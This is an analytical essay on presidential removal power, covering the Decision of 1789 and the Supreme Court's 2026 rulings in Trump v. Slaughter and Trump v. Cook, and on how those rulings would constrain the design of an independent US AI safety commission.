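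Roberts has a stronger case on Madison. In Federalist No. 39, Madison wrote that the tenure of executive offices would generally be "a subject of legal regulation." Sotomayor cited this as evidence that Congress could regulate removal. Roberts thought Madison meant only fixed terms, which a president could cut short. In 1789, Madison proposed such a term for the comptroller of the Treasury, who would serve for a number of years "unless sooner removed by the President." But in the same debate, he said there might be "strong reasons" for an officer with partly judicial duties not to serve at the president's pleasure.

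Harrison agrees that the president must control policy but denies that this requires the power to remove officials. Congress could instead make the president's orders binding and punish officials who disobey them. It could also limit removal for a legitimate purpose, such as keeping party politics out of the civil service, provided the president kept effective control. But Congress could not limit removal to keep policy choices away from the president.

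Harrison therefore considers independent agencies unconstitutional, though he rejects the Court's reason for thinking so. Under his theory, Congress could protect an AI board's members from being fired only if the president could control their policy in some other way. Even protected members would have to carry out a lawful presidential decision to release a model.

### The Decision of 1789

The claim that Congress cannot limit removal relies heavily on a debate in the First Congress, which lawyers call the Decision of 1789. The House was creating the first executive departments, and Madison proposed that the president alone should be able to remove their secretaries. The proposal for a Department of Foreign Affairs came first, and members divided into four loose groups:

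- The "presidential" group thought that the Constitution already gave the president the power to remove officials.
- The "congressional" group thought that Congress could decide who had the power and on what terms.
- The "senatorial" group thought that the president needed the Senate's consent.
- The "impeachment" group thought that impeachment was the only way to remove an official.

The House first voted, by 33 or 34 to 20, for a bill that described the secretary as "to be removable by the President." Both the presidential and the congressional groups could support this wording because it did not specify where the removal power came from.

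Days later, Madison and Representative Egbert Benson proposed deleting those words and adding a clause about who would keep the department's records if the president removed the secretary. The House voted separately to add the new clause, to delete the old words and to pass the bill, with a different coalition in the majority each time. The Senate then split 10–10, and Vice President John Adams broke the tie in the bill's favor.

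#### Two readings of the votes

In *Slaughter*, Roberts treated the change in wording as a decision that the president's power came from the Constitution. Benson had objected that the old wording seemed to grant the president a power he already had. Madison told Jefferson afterward that Congress had endorsed this view, and Representative Richard Bland Lee, who had argued against it, also wrote that Congress had decided the point. Congress then took the same approach to the War and Treasury departments. Bamzai and Prakash conclude that the three statutes "implicitly endorsed" a constitutional power of removal.

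Other scholars think Congress decided much less. In *The Indecisions of 1789*, which Sotomayor cited, the legal historian Jed Shugerman emphasizes that Madison and his allies reversed course during the debate and settled on ambiguous language. Nelson finds no majority either for the view that the Constitution let the president remove the secretary at will or for the view that Congress could decide. The bill passed because members who disagreed about the Constitution could all vote for it.

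Sotomayor also made a narrower argument that is harder to answer. Even if the House decided that presidents could remove officials without the Senate's consent, it never voted on whether Congress could limit the reasons for removal. Prakash, a leading defender of the removal power, had reached the same conclusion in 2006, writing that the decision "did not endorse the view that Congress lacked authority to modify" that power.

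Roberts considered these two questions "one and the same." He reasoned that if the Constitution gives the president the removal power, Congress cannot restrict it, just as it cannot restrict pardons. His best evidence is Madison's statement during the debate that the legislature had "no right to diminish or modify" executive power. But the Congressional Research Service notes that Madison had earlier said Congress could decide the terms on which officials held office. The comparison with pardons is also weak, because the Constitution expressly grants the pardon power but does not mention a presidential removal power.

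Politicians continued to disagree about the removal power after 1789. Attorney General William Wirt advised President James Monroe in 1818 that the president could remove an official at will, but reasoned that Congress would have said so clearly if it had wanted the official to have more permanent tenure. Senator Daniel Webster argued in 1835 that Congress could regulate tenure, though by 1850 he regarded the president's power as settled.

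From 1887 on, Congress regularly protected commissioners from removal, and Sotomayor thought 140 years of this practice deserved great weight. Roberts replied that practice alone cannot make a law constitutional. Congress had also passed nearly 300 legislative vetoes, provisions that let it cancel executive actions without passing a new law, before the Court rejected them in 1983. Sotomayor answered that legislative vetoes broke the Constitution's explicit rules for making law, and that no explicit rule forbids protection from removal.

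The events of 1789 are good evidence that a president can fire a secretary of state without asking the Senate, but poor evidence that Congress cannot protect a member of a regulatory commission from removal.

### Accountability to voters

The democratic argument for the theory is that voters need to know whom to blame. Madison described a "chain of dependence" in which the lowest officials depend on the president and the president depends on the people. Hamilton warned that when several people share power, they can hide their mistakes by blaming one another. Roberts relied on both to argue that voters should know whom to fire if an agency does badly. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, adds that control by one person gives policy energy and coherence.

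Supporters also doubt that independent agencies escape politics. Kagan wrote in 2001 that shielding an agency from the president tends to "enhance Congress's own authority" over it. Roberts quoted this in *Slaughter*, although Kagan joined the dissent. An agency that depends on Congress for its budget may be less independent than its statute suggests, and voters may find it harder to tell who influences it.

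Opponents answer that accountability is one value among several. The Volokh Conspiracy grants that the argument for presidential control is strong, but suggests that fair hearings, or keeping financial regulation out of partisan hands, may sometimes matter more. Sotomayor added that agencies with removal protections still responded to elections. The FTC's priorities changed under Presidents Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden, as each gained influence by appointing commissioners and choosing the chair.

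An election every four years is also a weak check on a single decision. Each voter casts one vote on a president's whole record, from wars and prices to the work of hundreds of agencies. A president in a second term cannot run again. Voters cannot punish a decision that the government keeps secret, and voting a president out does not undo the harm a decision has caused.

These weaknesses matter much more for a decision to deploy an AGI system than for an ordinary regulation, which the next administration can repeal. A president might make the deployment decision in secret, and a successor might be unable to reverse it.

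Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, wrote separately that electoral accountability is good but "cannot be the only thing." He worried that presidents would now control the agencies' power to make rules and judge disputes as well as to enforce the law. He quoted Madison's warning in *Federalist* No. 47 against gathering all these powers in the same hands, even elected ones.

Supporters of the theory can reply that voters have even less influence over a protected commissioner, and that Congress and the courts still restrain presidents between elections. But a majority of a board's members must agree before it acts, and for irreversible decisions that is a more valuable check than an election, which can only punish a president afterward.

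That argument about good government cannot by itself show what the Constitution permits. Nelson says he would be inclined to accept sweeping presidential control if the original meaning required it. Since he finds the text and history ambiguous, he thinks the justices should consider the consequences of giving one person so much power. Roberts believes the framers already made this choice when they rejected an executive council.

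## Trump v. Slaughter: the end of removal protection for regulators

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic commissioners and two Republicans. On his first day he named a new chair from among the commissioners, as the statute allows. The former chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as departing chairs customarily do, which left two commissioners from each party. In March, while the Senate was considering Khan's replacement, Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya.

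Trump told Slaughter and Bedoya that their service on the Federal Trade Commission was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities and that Article II gave him the authority to remove them. He did not accuse either of them of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the grounds for removal listed in the FTC Act. Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey from the same commission for much the same reason, when the same clause was in force. Slaughter and Bedoya sued together, but Bedoya later resigned, and Slaughter continued the case alone.

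### Fifteen months in the courts

Trump dismissed dozens of officials who were protected by statute from removal, and members of at least eight agencies sued, according to the Congressional Research Service. Several of these lawsuits reached the Supreme Court before Slaughter's, including those of Gwynne Wilcox and Cathy Harris, which the Court handled together. Wilcox had served on the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which polices unfair labor practices and supervises union elections. Harris had served on the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears appeals from federal employees facing discipline. Trial judges in Washington reinstated both in March 2025 because *Humphrey's Executor* was still the law.

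The Supreme Court suspended those rulings on May 22 in *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), a two-page unsigned order. The majority predicted that the government would show that both boards exercise "considerable executive power." It also decided that leaving a fired official in power during the lawsuits would hurt the government more than a wrongful dismissal would hurt the official. The majority did not mention *Humphrey's Executor*, and it said its reasoning did not extend to the Federal Reserve.

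Kagan, dissenting with Sotomayor and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, objected that the majority was using an emergency order to change the law without full argument. She also thought the majority had weighed the wrong harm, because the public's loss of boards that worked as Congress had designed them mattered far more than two officials' loss of their "nifty jobs."

Lower courts followed the 1935 precedent despite a strong hint that it would not last. On July 17 a trial judge ruled for Slaughter and barred the administration from interfering with her work. A week later, in the *Order denying defendants' motion for stay pending appeal* (2025), the judge refused to suspend that ruling and declined to "usurp" the Supreme Court's right to overrule its own decisions.

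The government argued on appeal that the 1935 ruling no longer covered the FTC because the agency's powers had grown. Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges disagreed in *Slaughter v. Trump* (2025), finding that the FTC of 1935 could already make rules, investigate companies, bring complaints and order companies to stop illegal practices. The main addition was the power to seek monetary penalties, which Congress granted in 1975. The FTC can seek them only in court, and normally only if the Justice Department declines to handle the case.

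That ruling came on September 2. Six days later Roberts put Slaughter's reinstatement on hold, as the law firm Keller and Heckman's *SCOTUS Stays Federal Appeals Court Order Reinstating Fired FTC Commissioner* reports. On September 22 the full Court extended the hold and took the case without waiting for the appeals court to finish. It asked the parties to argue whether the FTC's removal protection was constitutional and whether a court can prevent a person's removal from public office at all.

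Counting the appeals court's earlier hold in July, the orders reinstating Slaughter were in force for only about ten days of the fifteen months between her dismissal and the final decision. *Humphrey's Executor* therefore did little to keep her in her job even while it was binding. An official likely to vote against releasing an AI model could be out of office long before a court decided whether the firing was legal.

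The justices heard argument on December 8, 2025. Roberts called *Humphrey's Executor* a "dried husk," according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court expands Trump's power over the federal bureaucracy*.

### The decision of June 2026

On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump. Roberts wrote the majority opinion, and Sotomayor wrote a dissent that Kagan and Jackson joined. Because the Court ruled that the removal protection was invalid, it did not need to decide whether judges can reinstate a fired official.

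Besides recounting the founding era, the majority explained why it would not follow a 91-year-old precedent. Roberts thought the 1935 opinion had simply relabeled executive powers as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", and that later decisions had contradicted it. Judges also disagreed about which agencies the precedent covered. Some thought it protected every multimember agency, others only those balanced by party or those closely resembling the FTC of 1935. Sotomayor replied that most of this disagreement was about a year old and that the Court's own emergency orders had caused it.

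Slaughter's lawyers conceded that the president could fire purely executive officers at will and that *Seila Law* was correct. They asked the Court to uphold removal protection wherever Congress had a reasonable basis for it. Roberts answered that under such a rule Congress could take the Environmental Protection Agency, the Commerce Department and most of the Justice Department out of the president's control.

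Sotomayor pointed out that Congress had done nothing of the kind in the 90 years when *Humphrey's Executor* might have allowed it. If Congress ever tried, she wrote, courts could still apply *Morrison* and strike down any removal limit that kept presidents from doing their constitutional job. Her test would have been harder to apply than the majority's, but it would have limited Congress more than Roberts suggested.

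### The test for executive power

Roberts put the rule in one sentence. An agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties." He then named three things the FTC does that meet this description:

- It writes rules with the force of law. Congress banned "unfair or deceptive" practices, for example, and left the FTC to decide what the ban covers.
- It investigates companies and judges cases against them in-house. A company may have to obey the resulting order, or risk penalties, before any court has heard the case.
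- It sues in federal court on behalf of the United States. One such suit, against Amazon, ended in a $2.5 billion judgment in 2025.

The FTC exercises all three powers under about 80 statutes, so Roberts said the case was not close. He did not say whether one of the three would have been enough, but his reasoning suggests that it would, because he called each power executive in its own right. *Seila Law* had left room for removal protection at commissions without "substantial" executive power, and the *Wilcox* order had referred to "considerable" power, so the amount still seemed to matter. But in *Slaughter*, Roberts preserved *Humphrey's Executor* only for an agency that exercises "no part" of the executive power.

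He also thought the FTC had exercised executive power in 1935, whatever the Court believed at the time. The appeals court's comparison of the FTC's 1935 and current powers therefore made no difference. Congress could not keep an AI board independent by limiting it to the powers the FTC had in 1935.

The majority said it was not ruling on officials at other agencies. Sotomayor listed several agencies whose officials she expected to lose protection, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The ruling probably also affects agencies whose statutes never mentioned removal. Gorsuch noted that SEC commissioners have no formal protection but had been independent in practice "until today."

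### What the Court left open

Roberts listed several matters that the decision did not settle. Thomas joined the rest of the opinion but not that part, so only five justices endorsed the list.

#### Bodies that investigate and report

Roberts wrote that Congress may still create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions." He drew on a 1976 case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature," which can count as helping Congress make laws. A body that studied AI models and reported its findings might qualify.

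The limits of this category are unclear. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies likely to lose their removal protection. If she is right, investigating accidents for the executive branch differs legally from investigating them for Congress, even when the work is the same.

#### Functions with a history outside the executive

Some functions may be exempt from the rule because they have traditionally been outside the president's control. Roberts's only example was the Federal Reserve, which kept its protection in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day.

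#### Specialized courts

Article III of the Constitution gives federal judges life tenure, but Congress has also created courts, such as the Tax Court, whose judges serve fixed terms. Roberts said that these judges' protection from removal raised a "different set of questions." He criticized *Wiener*, the 1958 case about the War Claims Commission, as thinly reasoned, but did not expressly overrule it.

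A tribunal that hears companies' appeals when they are denied an AI license might fit here, though a body that mainly judges cases may still not qualify. Three days before the argument in *Slaughter*, the D.C. Circuit held in *Gwynne A. Wilcox v. Donald J. Trump* (2025) that the NLRB and the MSPB both wield substantial executive power. The MSPB spends most of its time on employment disputes, but it can also order agencies to comply with its decisions, stop the pay of most employees who refuse, issue regulations and send its own lawyers to court.

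Samuel Estreicher, a New York University law professor who filed a brief supporting Slaughter, suggests how Congress could design a tribunal to avoid these problems. His *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals*, published in The Regulatory Review, proposes a tribunal that could not write binding rules or impose penalties. Its orders would have no force until a court enforced them, and someone answerable to the president, or the company itself, would decide whether to go to court. Each president could also appoint a majority of its members by the midterm elections of a first term.

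Estreicher considers purely advisory rulings even safer. He admits that they would give the parties less assurance of an independent decision and that good candidates might not want the job.

#### Inferior officers and the civil service

The Court did not say whether Congress can still protect officials below the heads of agencies from removal. It upheld such protection in 1886 for an inferior officer appointed by a department head, and again in 1988 in *Morrison*. It has not overruled either decision. But Roberts wrote broadly that the president "may remove his subordinates at will," and he quoted Madison's description of a chain of dependence that reaches the "lowest officers."

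At oral argument, the government did not deny that its logic extended to inferior officers and perhaps to career civil servants. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law scholar at Columbia, told the Washington Post that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad," ABA Journal reported. She noted that the Court had not named an exception for the civil service. If courts took the language literally, the staff who test AI models for the government would be among those affected.

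### An AI safety commission, power by power

Suppose Congress created an AI Safety Commission modeled on the FTC, with the same for-cause removal protection. Developers would need a license from the commission before a large training run. The commission would also write safety rules, fine and sue companies, test their models, and publish its findings.

| Power | Would it bring at-will removal? | Reason |
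|---|---|---|
| Writing safety rules | Yes | The rules would bind developers, as the FTC's bind other companies. |
| Licensing training runs | Almost certainly | A refusal would stop a particular company from acting. |
| Fining companies | Yes, unless the fine is only a recommendation | The commission would be punishing a private party. |
| Suing in the government's name | Yes | Roberts put this power at the core of executive authority. |
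| Testing models | It depends on compulsion and legal effect | Voluntary research differs from checking compliance. |
| Publishing findings | Probably not | The commission would be informing Congress and the public. |

*Slaughter* did not discuss licensing in detail, but the commission would almost certainly exercise executive power when licensing, because it would apply a statute to a company's plans and issue a binding decision. Estreicher reaches the same conclusion about merger approval, a similar power that he thinks must belong to the president or someone acting for the president.

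Congress has slightly more freedom to protect officials from removal when they assess fines. In 2026 the Supreme Court decided 8–1 that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could assess penalties without a jury, because a company owed nothing until it accepted the assessment or lost a new case in court. Estreicher thinks Congress could protect officials whose decisions are advisory in this sense. The AI commission could then recommend a fine, but a Justice Department under the president's control would presumably decide whether to pursue it, so a president could spare a developer by leaving the recommendation unenforced.

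Testing is the hardest power to classify. If developers submitted models voluntarily and the commission could not penalize them, its work would resemble research. But if the commission could demand access to a model to check whether the developer was obeying the rules, a court would probably consider these compulsory safety tests executive, since Roberts treated the FTC's investigations of compliance as part of its executive work.

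Congress might try to keep the testers independent by passing a statute that bans the release of any model that fails their tests, so that the commission would never have to issue an order. But the commission's finding would still decide whether a particular company could sell a particular product, and a court could easily see that as enforcing the law against a private party. Testers are most likely to keep their removal protection if their findings have no legal effect, but those findings are also the easiest for developers to ignore.

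Combining all six powers in one commission would make matters worse, because a president who can fire commissioners over licensing decisions can also fire them for publishing an embarrassing test result. Congress would therefore have a better chance of protecting the testers if it put them in a separate body that only tested and published its findings. The licensing body would still answer to the president and could disregard those findings, but it would have to do so publicly.

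### The powers survive the protection

If a court struck down the combined commission's removal protection, it would probably sever that provision and leave the rest of the statute in force, as the Supreme Court did with the CFPB. Roberts wrote in a footnote in *Slaughter* that the Court usually removes the invalid protection, "leaving the remainder intact." The FTC kept its powers under all 80 or so statutes, although by the day of the decision it had only two commissioners and no Democrats.

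The AI commission would likewise keep its power to license training runs, so Congress would have created a strong regulator under the president's control.

#### Gorsuch's warning

Gorsuch thought Congress might never have given independent agencies so much power to make rules and judge disputes if it had known that presidents would control those agencies. He wrote that those powers still exist and "have just been reassigned to the President."

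He was especially concerned about presidents using several agencies together. A company out of favor with the White House might survive an FCC investigation, but then the FTC could outlaw one of its long-standing practices and the SEC could create a new crime and prosecute the company for it. An AI developer that had angered a president could face the same treatment, as well as a license review.

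Congress would also find it hard to take the powers back. It needs only a simple majority and the president's signature to give an agency power, but a later president who benefits from the law can veto its repeal, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch called this a "ratchet effect."

His preferred remedy is for courts to enforce the rule that only Congress may make laws, demand clear statutory authority for extraordinary regulatory powers, and send more disputes to judges and juries. No other justice joined his opinion, but a statute that told a commission to license "safe" models and let it define "safe" would be an obvious target for this approach. If Congress wrote detailed standards into the statute, it would reduce that risk and leave the president less discretion to exploit.

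#### Congress's bargain

Sotomayor accused the majority of a "bait and switch." For decades the Court had told Congress that it could create independent commissions, and Congress had given them power on that understanding. She cited a historian's finding that no one had proposed an FTC that was not independent. Within weeks of *Humphrey's Executor*, the House had amended the bill creating the NLRB to add the removal protection the Court had just approved.

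She suggested that if the FTC had gained too much executive power since 1935, a court could instead strike out the objectionable powers and leave the commissioners' removal protection in place. The Court had done something similar in 2021, when it cured a defect in the appointment of patent judges by changing their powers. The same remedy might leave the AI commission protected and able to test and publish, but unable to license, fine or sue.

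Roberts answered that Congress could not legitimately rely on a ruling that let it take power from the president. He compared the claim to "adverse possession," the rule that lets a person gain title to land by occupying it long enough. He also said that what Congress would have wanted mattered only to severability, which was not before the Court. On that question, he could point out that Sotomayor and Kagan had voted in *Seila Law* to remove the CFPB director's protection and keep the bureau's powers.

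Roberts was right that they had supported that remedy, but their support does not resolve Sotomayor's complaint. A court can decide that Congress would prefer an agency under the president to none, and still leave Congress with an agency it would never have voted to create. But the footnote leaves future litigants free to argue that Congress would have preferred no agency.

### The argument that little has changed

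MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, calls the ruling a mistake but expects it to increase presidential power only slightly. Presidents could already choose the chairs of most commissions, and the chair sets an agency's priorities. The FCC adopted net neutrality rules under Obama's chair and repealed them under Trump's, and neither president had to fire a commissioner. Presidents have long been able to fire the heads of the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency at will, so *Slaughter* did not change their position.

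The events at the FTC partly support this view. Khan's resignation would have given Trump a 3–2 majority once the Senate confirmed her replacement. Firing Slaughter and Bedoya gave him a majority somewhat sooner and removed two dissenters, but he would have controlled the commission's general direction anyway.

A chair can set a commission's agenda but cannot make colleagues vote for a particular result in an individual case. MacCarthy accepts that a president can now influence specific cases by removing any commissioner inclined to vote the "wrong" way. He still prefers a bipartisan commission to a single administrator for regulating technology companies, because its members would have some freedom to decide for themselves and firing too many of them could leave it without a quorum.

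For most regulation, an agency's general direction may well matter more than any one vote. Frontier AI is more likely to produce single decisions with very large consequences, such as whether to license a training run or allow a model's release. Before *Slaughter*, a president who wanted a release that their own appointee opposed had to persuade that commissioner or wait for the term to end, but now the president can fire the commissioner before the vote.

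## Trump v. Cook: why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

Lisa Cook joined the Federal Reserve's seven-member Board of Governors in 2022, and her current term runs until 2038. On August 20, 2025, William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. In 2021, before she joined the board, Cook took out mortgages on properties in Michigan and Georgia two weeks apart. Pulte alleged that she had claimed each property as her main home, which often gets a borrower a lower interest rate. Cook denies committing fraud.

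Less than half an hour after Pulte's post, Trump wrote online that "Cook must resign, now!!!" Five days later he sent her a letter saying she was fired. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. The Federal Reserve Act allows it only "for cause," and Trump gave the mortgage allegations as his cause. Cook argues that he really wanted to force the Fed to cut interest rates.

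Cook sued, and in September a trial judge ordered the Fed to let her keep working during the lawsuit. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. The Court refused, 5–4, on June 29, 2026, the same day it ended removal protection for FTC commissioners in *Slaughter*. Roberts wrote the majority opinion in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), joined by Kavanaugh and the three justices who dissented in *Slaughter*. Only Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases.

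### Four limits on firing a governor

The government did not dispute that Congress could protect Fed governors from removal, but it argued that the protection was too weak to keep Cook in office. Roberts thought the government's arguments would reduce for-cause protection to little more than at-will employment, and he set four limits on the president.

Courts may review whether cause exists. The government said the statute left that judgment to the president alone, but conceded that a court could intervene if a president gave no cause. Roberts replied that judges cannot tell whether a president has given a cause without deciding what "cause" means.

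The cause must also meet a "substantial threshold." The government would have accepted any concern about a governor's "conduct, ability, fitness, or competence," other than a policy disagreement. Cook wanted to limit cause to poor performance in office or ineligibility for the job, so that private conduct before her appointment could not count. Roberts rejected both definitions. He wrote that whether a cause is sufficient depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The question is whether the governor is unfit or the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement. If any past misstep were enough for removal, governors would have that risk in mind when they voted. Roberts did not say whether mortgage fraud, if proved, would be enough.

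Before firing a governor, the president must give notice and a chance to respond. The Federal Reserve Act mentions neither, but the Court had said in 1901 that both are "essential" when an official has a fixed term, and Roberts read that rule into the Act. The president has to explain the evidence, provide a way to reply and set a deadline, but need not hold a trial or even a meeting. The government claimed that Trump's social media post was enough notice. Roberts disagreed and decided the case on this ground, because the post linked to a news article and did not invite a reply.

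A court may also keep the official in office during the lawsuit. The government, supported by Thomas, argued that judges could at most award back pay later. Roberts answered that courts had long protected officials in their posts during disputes over those posts. Without that power, a president could fire a governor illegally and benefit from it for years. Slaughter's reinstatement orders were in force for about ten days, whereas Cook still had her seat in mid-November 2026, nearly fifteen months after Trump's letter.

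This last limit may help officials at other agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), an official who shows, among other things, that the firing was probably unlawful can stay in office while the case proceeds. But after *Slaughter*, the head of an AI licensing agency could rarely show that.

The limits would be more useful to an AI official whose protection was valid, perhaps a chief evaluator serving under a cabinet secretary. The 1901 rule is not specific to banking, so it should entitle an evaluator with a fixed term and for-cause protection to notice and a chance to respond. The high threshold for cause might not apply, since Roberts based it on the Fed's "unique historical status and role." Congress could reduce that uncertainty by listing the permitted causes in the statute.

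### The second attempt to remove Cook

Roberts noted that Trump could try again if he followed the required procedure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Trump promised the same day to "take appropriate action immediately." In October he set up a committee to investigate Cook and ordered her to attend a White House hearing in early November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026).

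The White House calls the panel a "committee of inquiry." President Taft used a body of that name before firing two members of a customs board, and Roberts had cited Taft's committee as an example of more procedure than the law requires. The members of Trump's panel are Kevin Hassett, his top economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom he appointed to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labor secretary. They will recommend whether there is cause to fire Cook.

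Cook has refused to appear. In November her lawyer called the committee a "façade" for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The administration has warned that the committee may hold her absence against her. It set a new hearing for December 14, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). The lawsuit was still pending in mid-November, with no final ruling on whether the allegations amount to cause.

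If Trump fires Cook after the hearing, judges may have to decide whether a panel of the president's allies can give her a fair chance to respond. The Supreme Court did not require a neutral panel. A president willing to wait can probably satisfy the procedural rules, so Cook's job will likely depend on how judges apply the threshold for cause.

### The test based on the early national banks

The government had not challenged the Fed's protection from removal, but Thomas argued in dissent that it was unconstitutional. Roberts responded to that argument. The Court had signaled its view in May 2025, when its order in *Wilcox* called the Fed a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States. Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025) quoted the passage while Trump was threatening to fire Cook.

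During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. It then chartered a bank whose directors answered to private stockholders. The First Congress followed that model in 1791 with the First Bank, which the government owned only in part. Alexander Hamilton argued that the bank should be "under a private not a public Direction," because people would not trust its credit if they suspected political manipulation. The Second Bank, founded in 1816, had 25 directors. The president appointed five and could remove them, and private stockholders chose the other 20.

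President Jackson vetoed an extension of the Second Bank's charter in 1832. After a series of financial panics, Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913. The Fed is much more powerful than the early banks, but Roberts asked only whether it was "consistent with the principles that underpin" its predecessors, a test he borrowed from a 2024 gun-rights case. He described the principle as keeping monetary policy free of political interference and concluded that the Fed was consistent with it.

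Whether other agencies qualify for protection depends heavily on how broadly a court states the principle. If the early banks show that Congress may protect any decision that politicians would be tempted to make for short-term gain, many agencies could qualify, including one for AI. Roberts limited the principle to monetary policy. He added in a footnote that the Court was not suggesting Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy."

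### Objections to the exception

Thomas replied that the early banks were not government regulators. They did not officially set monetary policy, supervise other banks or lend to banks in a crisis. Hamilton had defended the First Bank's constitutionality by saying its rules concerned only its own property. The people who designed the Fed looked to Europe instead. Paul Warburg, whom Thomas called its architect, admired the German central bank and ridiculed the American system as centuries out of date.

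The Board of Governors, by contrast, writes rules for commercial banks, can fine them up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting requirements, and bans individuals from working in banking. Under the test in *Slaughter*, an agency that carries out Congress's commands against private parties exercises executive power. Thomas pointed out that the majority never denied that the Fed does so.

The Second Bank's history is another problem for Roberts. The bank was independent because stockholders chose most of its directors, and the president could remove the five he appointed. The bank is therefore a good precedent for having private directors, but it does little to support protecting Cook, who is a presidential appointee.

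Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the Court should not have reached the constitutional question, which neither side had briefed. She also found the ruling in "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, whose majority she had joined. "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" she asked, citing Sotomayor's dissent in *Slaughter*. Sotomayor had objected in that dissent that the majority exempted only monetary policy, though she joined Roberts in *Cook*. Barrett noted that the Court did not say whether all the Fed's regulatory powers were close enough to monetary policy, or whether history might justify other exceptions.

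Brookings, a think tank, expects historians to find Roberts's account superficial. Kavanaugh's separate opinion suggests that the economic consequences also mattered. He wrote that even temporary doubt about the Fed's status could cause turmoil in the world economy and confusion over whether the president could fire several governors at once. He was unwilling to take that risk to give the justices time to "further mull over an issue" they had considered for years.

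The exception is less secure than the Fed's importance would suggest. Five justices endorsed it, Thomas rejected it, and Barrett, Alito and Gorsuch did not decide whether the protection was constitutional. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter*, a political science commentary, observes that the Fed will need to keep its fifth vote, and that the Court did not decide whether a president can fire the heads of the Fed's twelve regional banks, who take turns voting on interest rates.

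### A Federal Reserve for AI

In "The AI Power Paradox" (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board. They modeled it on the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central bankers, finance ministries and regulators. Their board would also be international, so it would not settle who controls a US regulator. In Congress, neither Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework nor the later bills copied the Fed's structure.

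An American version might have governors with 14-year terms, its own funding, and power over large training runs and model releases. Congress could not easily create it by giving those powers to the Fed, because licensing AI models has little to do with monetary policy and Roberts declined to endorse that kind of addition.

Congress could instead copy the Fed's structure in a new agency. Private banks own the Fed's regional banks, whose representatives help set interest rates. Roberts mentioned both facts, and the Fed's control of its own budget, as signs of its distance from ordinary politics. An AI equivalent might have regional testing centers owned by AI developers. That would make the agency look more like the Fed but also give the developers a share in their own regulator. The agency would still lack the early history on which the Court relied.

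The search for that history matters because the Congressional Research Service thinks courts may look to examples from the founding era when they judge removal protection for other officials. An advocate's best example may be a 1790 law on merchant seamen. If the first mate and a majority of the crew thought a ship was unfit for its voyage, they could require the captain to return to port. A judge or justice of the peace then appointed three maritime experts to inspect the ship and used their report to decide whether it could sail.

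The First Congress therefore let experts outside the president's control examine a dangerous technology and let a judge stop its use. An advocate could also cite an 1838 law on steamboats, whose boilers often exploded. The law had federal judges appoint skilled inspectors and barred anyone with a financial interest in making the engines from the job.

These laws are closer to AI safety testing than the First Bank is, but they would probably not protect an AI licensing agency's independence. The 1790 inspectors examined individual ships after complaints and had no power over the industry. That law is a better precedent for expert examiners who assist a court. The steamboat law came almost fifty years later, and its inspectors did not write rules. When Congress created supervising inspectors with rulemaking duties in 1852, it had the president appoint them with the Senate's consent. A court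 could take that as evidence that industry-wide regulation belongs under the president.

The vote count is also unfavorable. Even with all three *Slaughter* dissenters, an AI agency would need two more votes from the six justices in the majority. Roberts and Kavanaugh are the most likely, because they made the exception for the Fed, but both stressed that it is unique. Kavanaugh's worry about sudden economic turmoil would also apply less to an agency that did not yet exist. Paul, Weiss considers the limits of the exceptions unclear, so removal protection for an AI agency that licenses models could survive, but Congress should expect it to fail.

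### What independence does for central banks

Central banks provide the best evidence on whether shielding officials from politicians improves policy. The usual theory comes from Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) and Robert Barro and David Gordon (1983). It holds that governments are tempted to promise low inflation and then break the promise, because unexpected inflation makes wages already agreed cheaper for employers and so can raise employment for a while.

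In a simple version of the model, *p* is inflation and *e* is the inflation that people expect. The government gains *b*(*p* − *e*) from surprising people and loses *ap*²/2 from inflation itself, where *b* and *a* measure how much it cares about each. Once people have formed their expectations, its best choice is *p* = *b*/*a*. But people can work this out in advance, so they expect *b*/*a* too. The surprise disappears, and the country has inflation with no extra jobs. A central banker who dislikes inflation more has a larger *a* and delivers lower inflation without reducing average employment.

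Early comparisons between countries fit this prediction well. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988, using an index of central bank independence. Inflation averaged about 3 percent in Germany and Switzerland, which scored highest, and about 8 percent in Spain and New Zealand, which scored lowest. Independence had no clear relationship with economic growth or unemployment.

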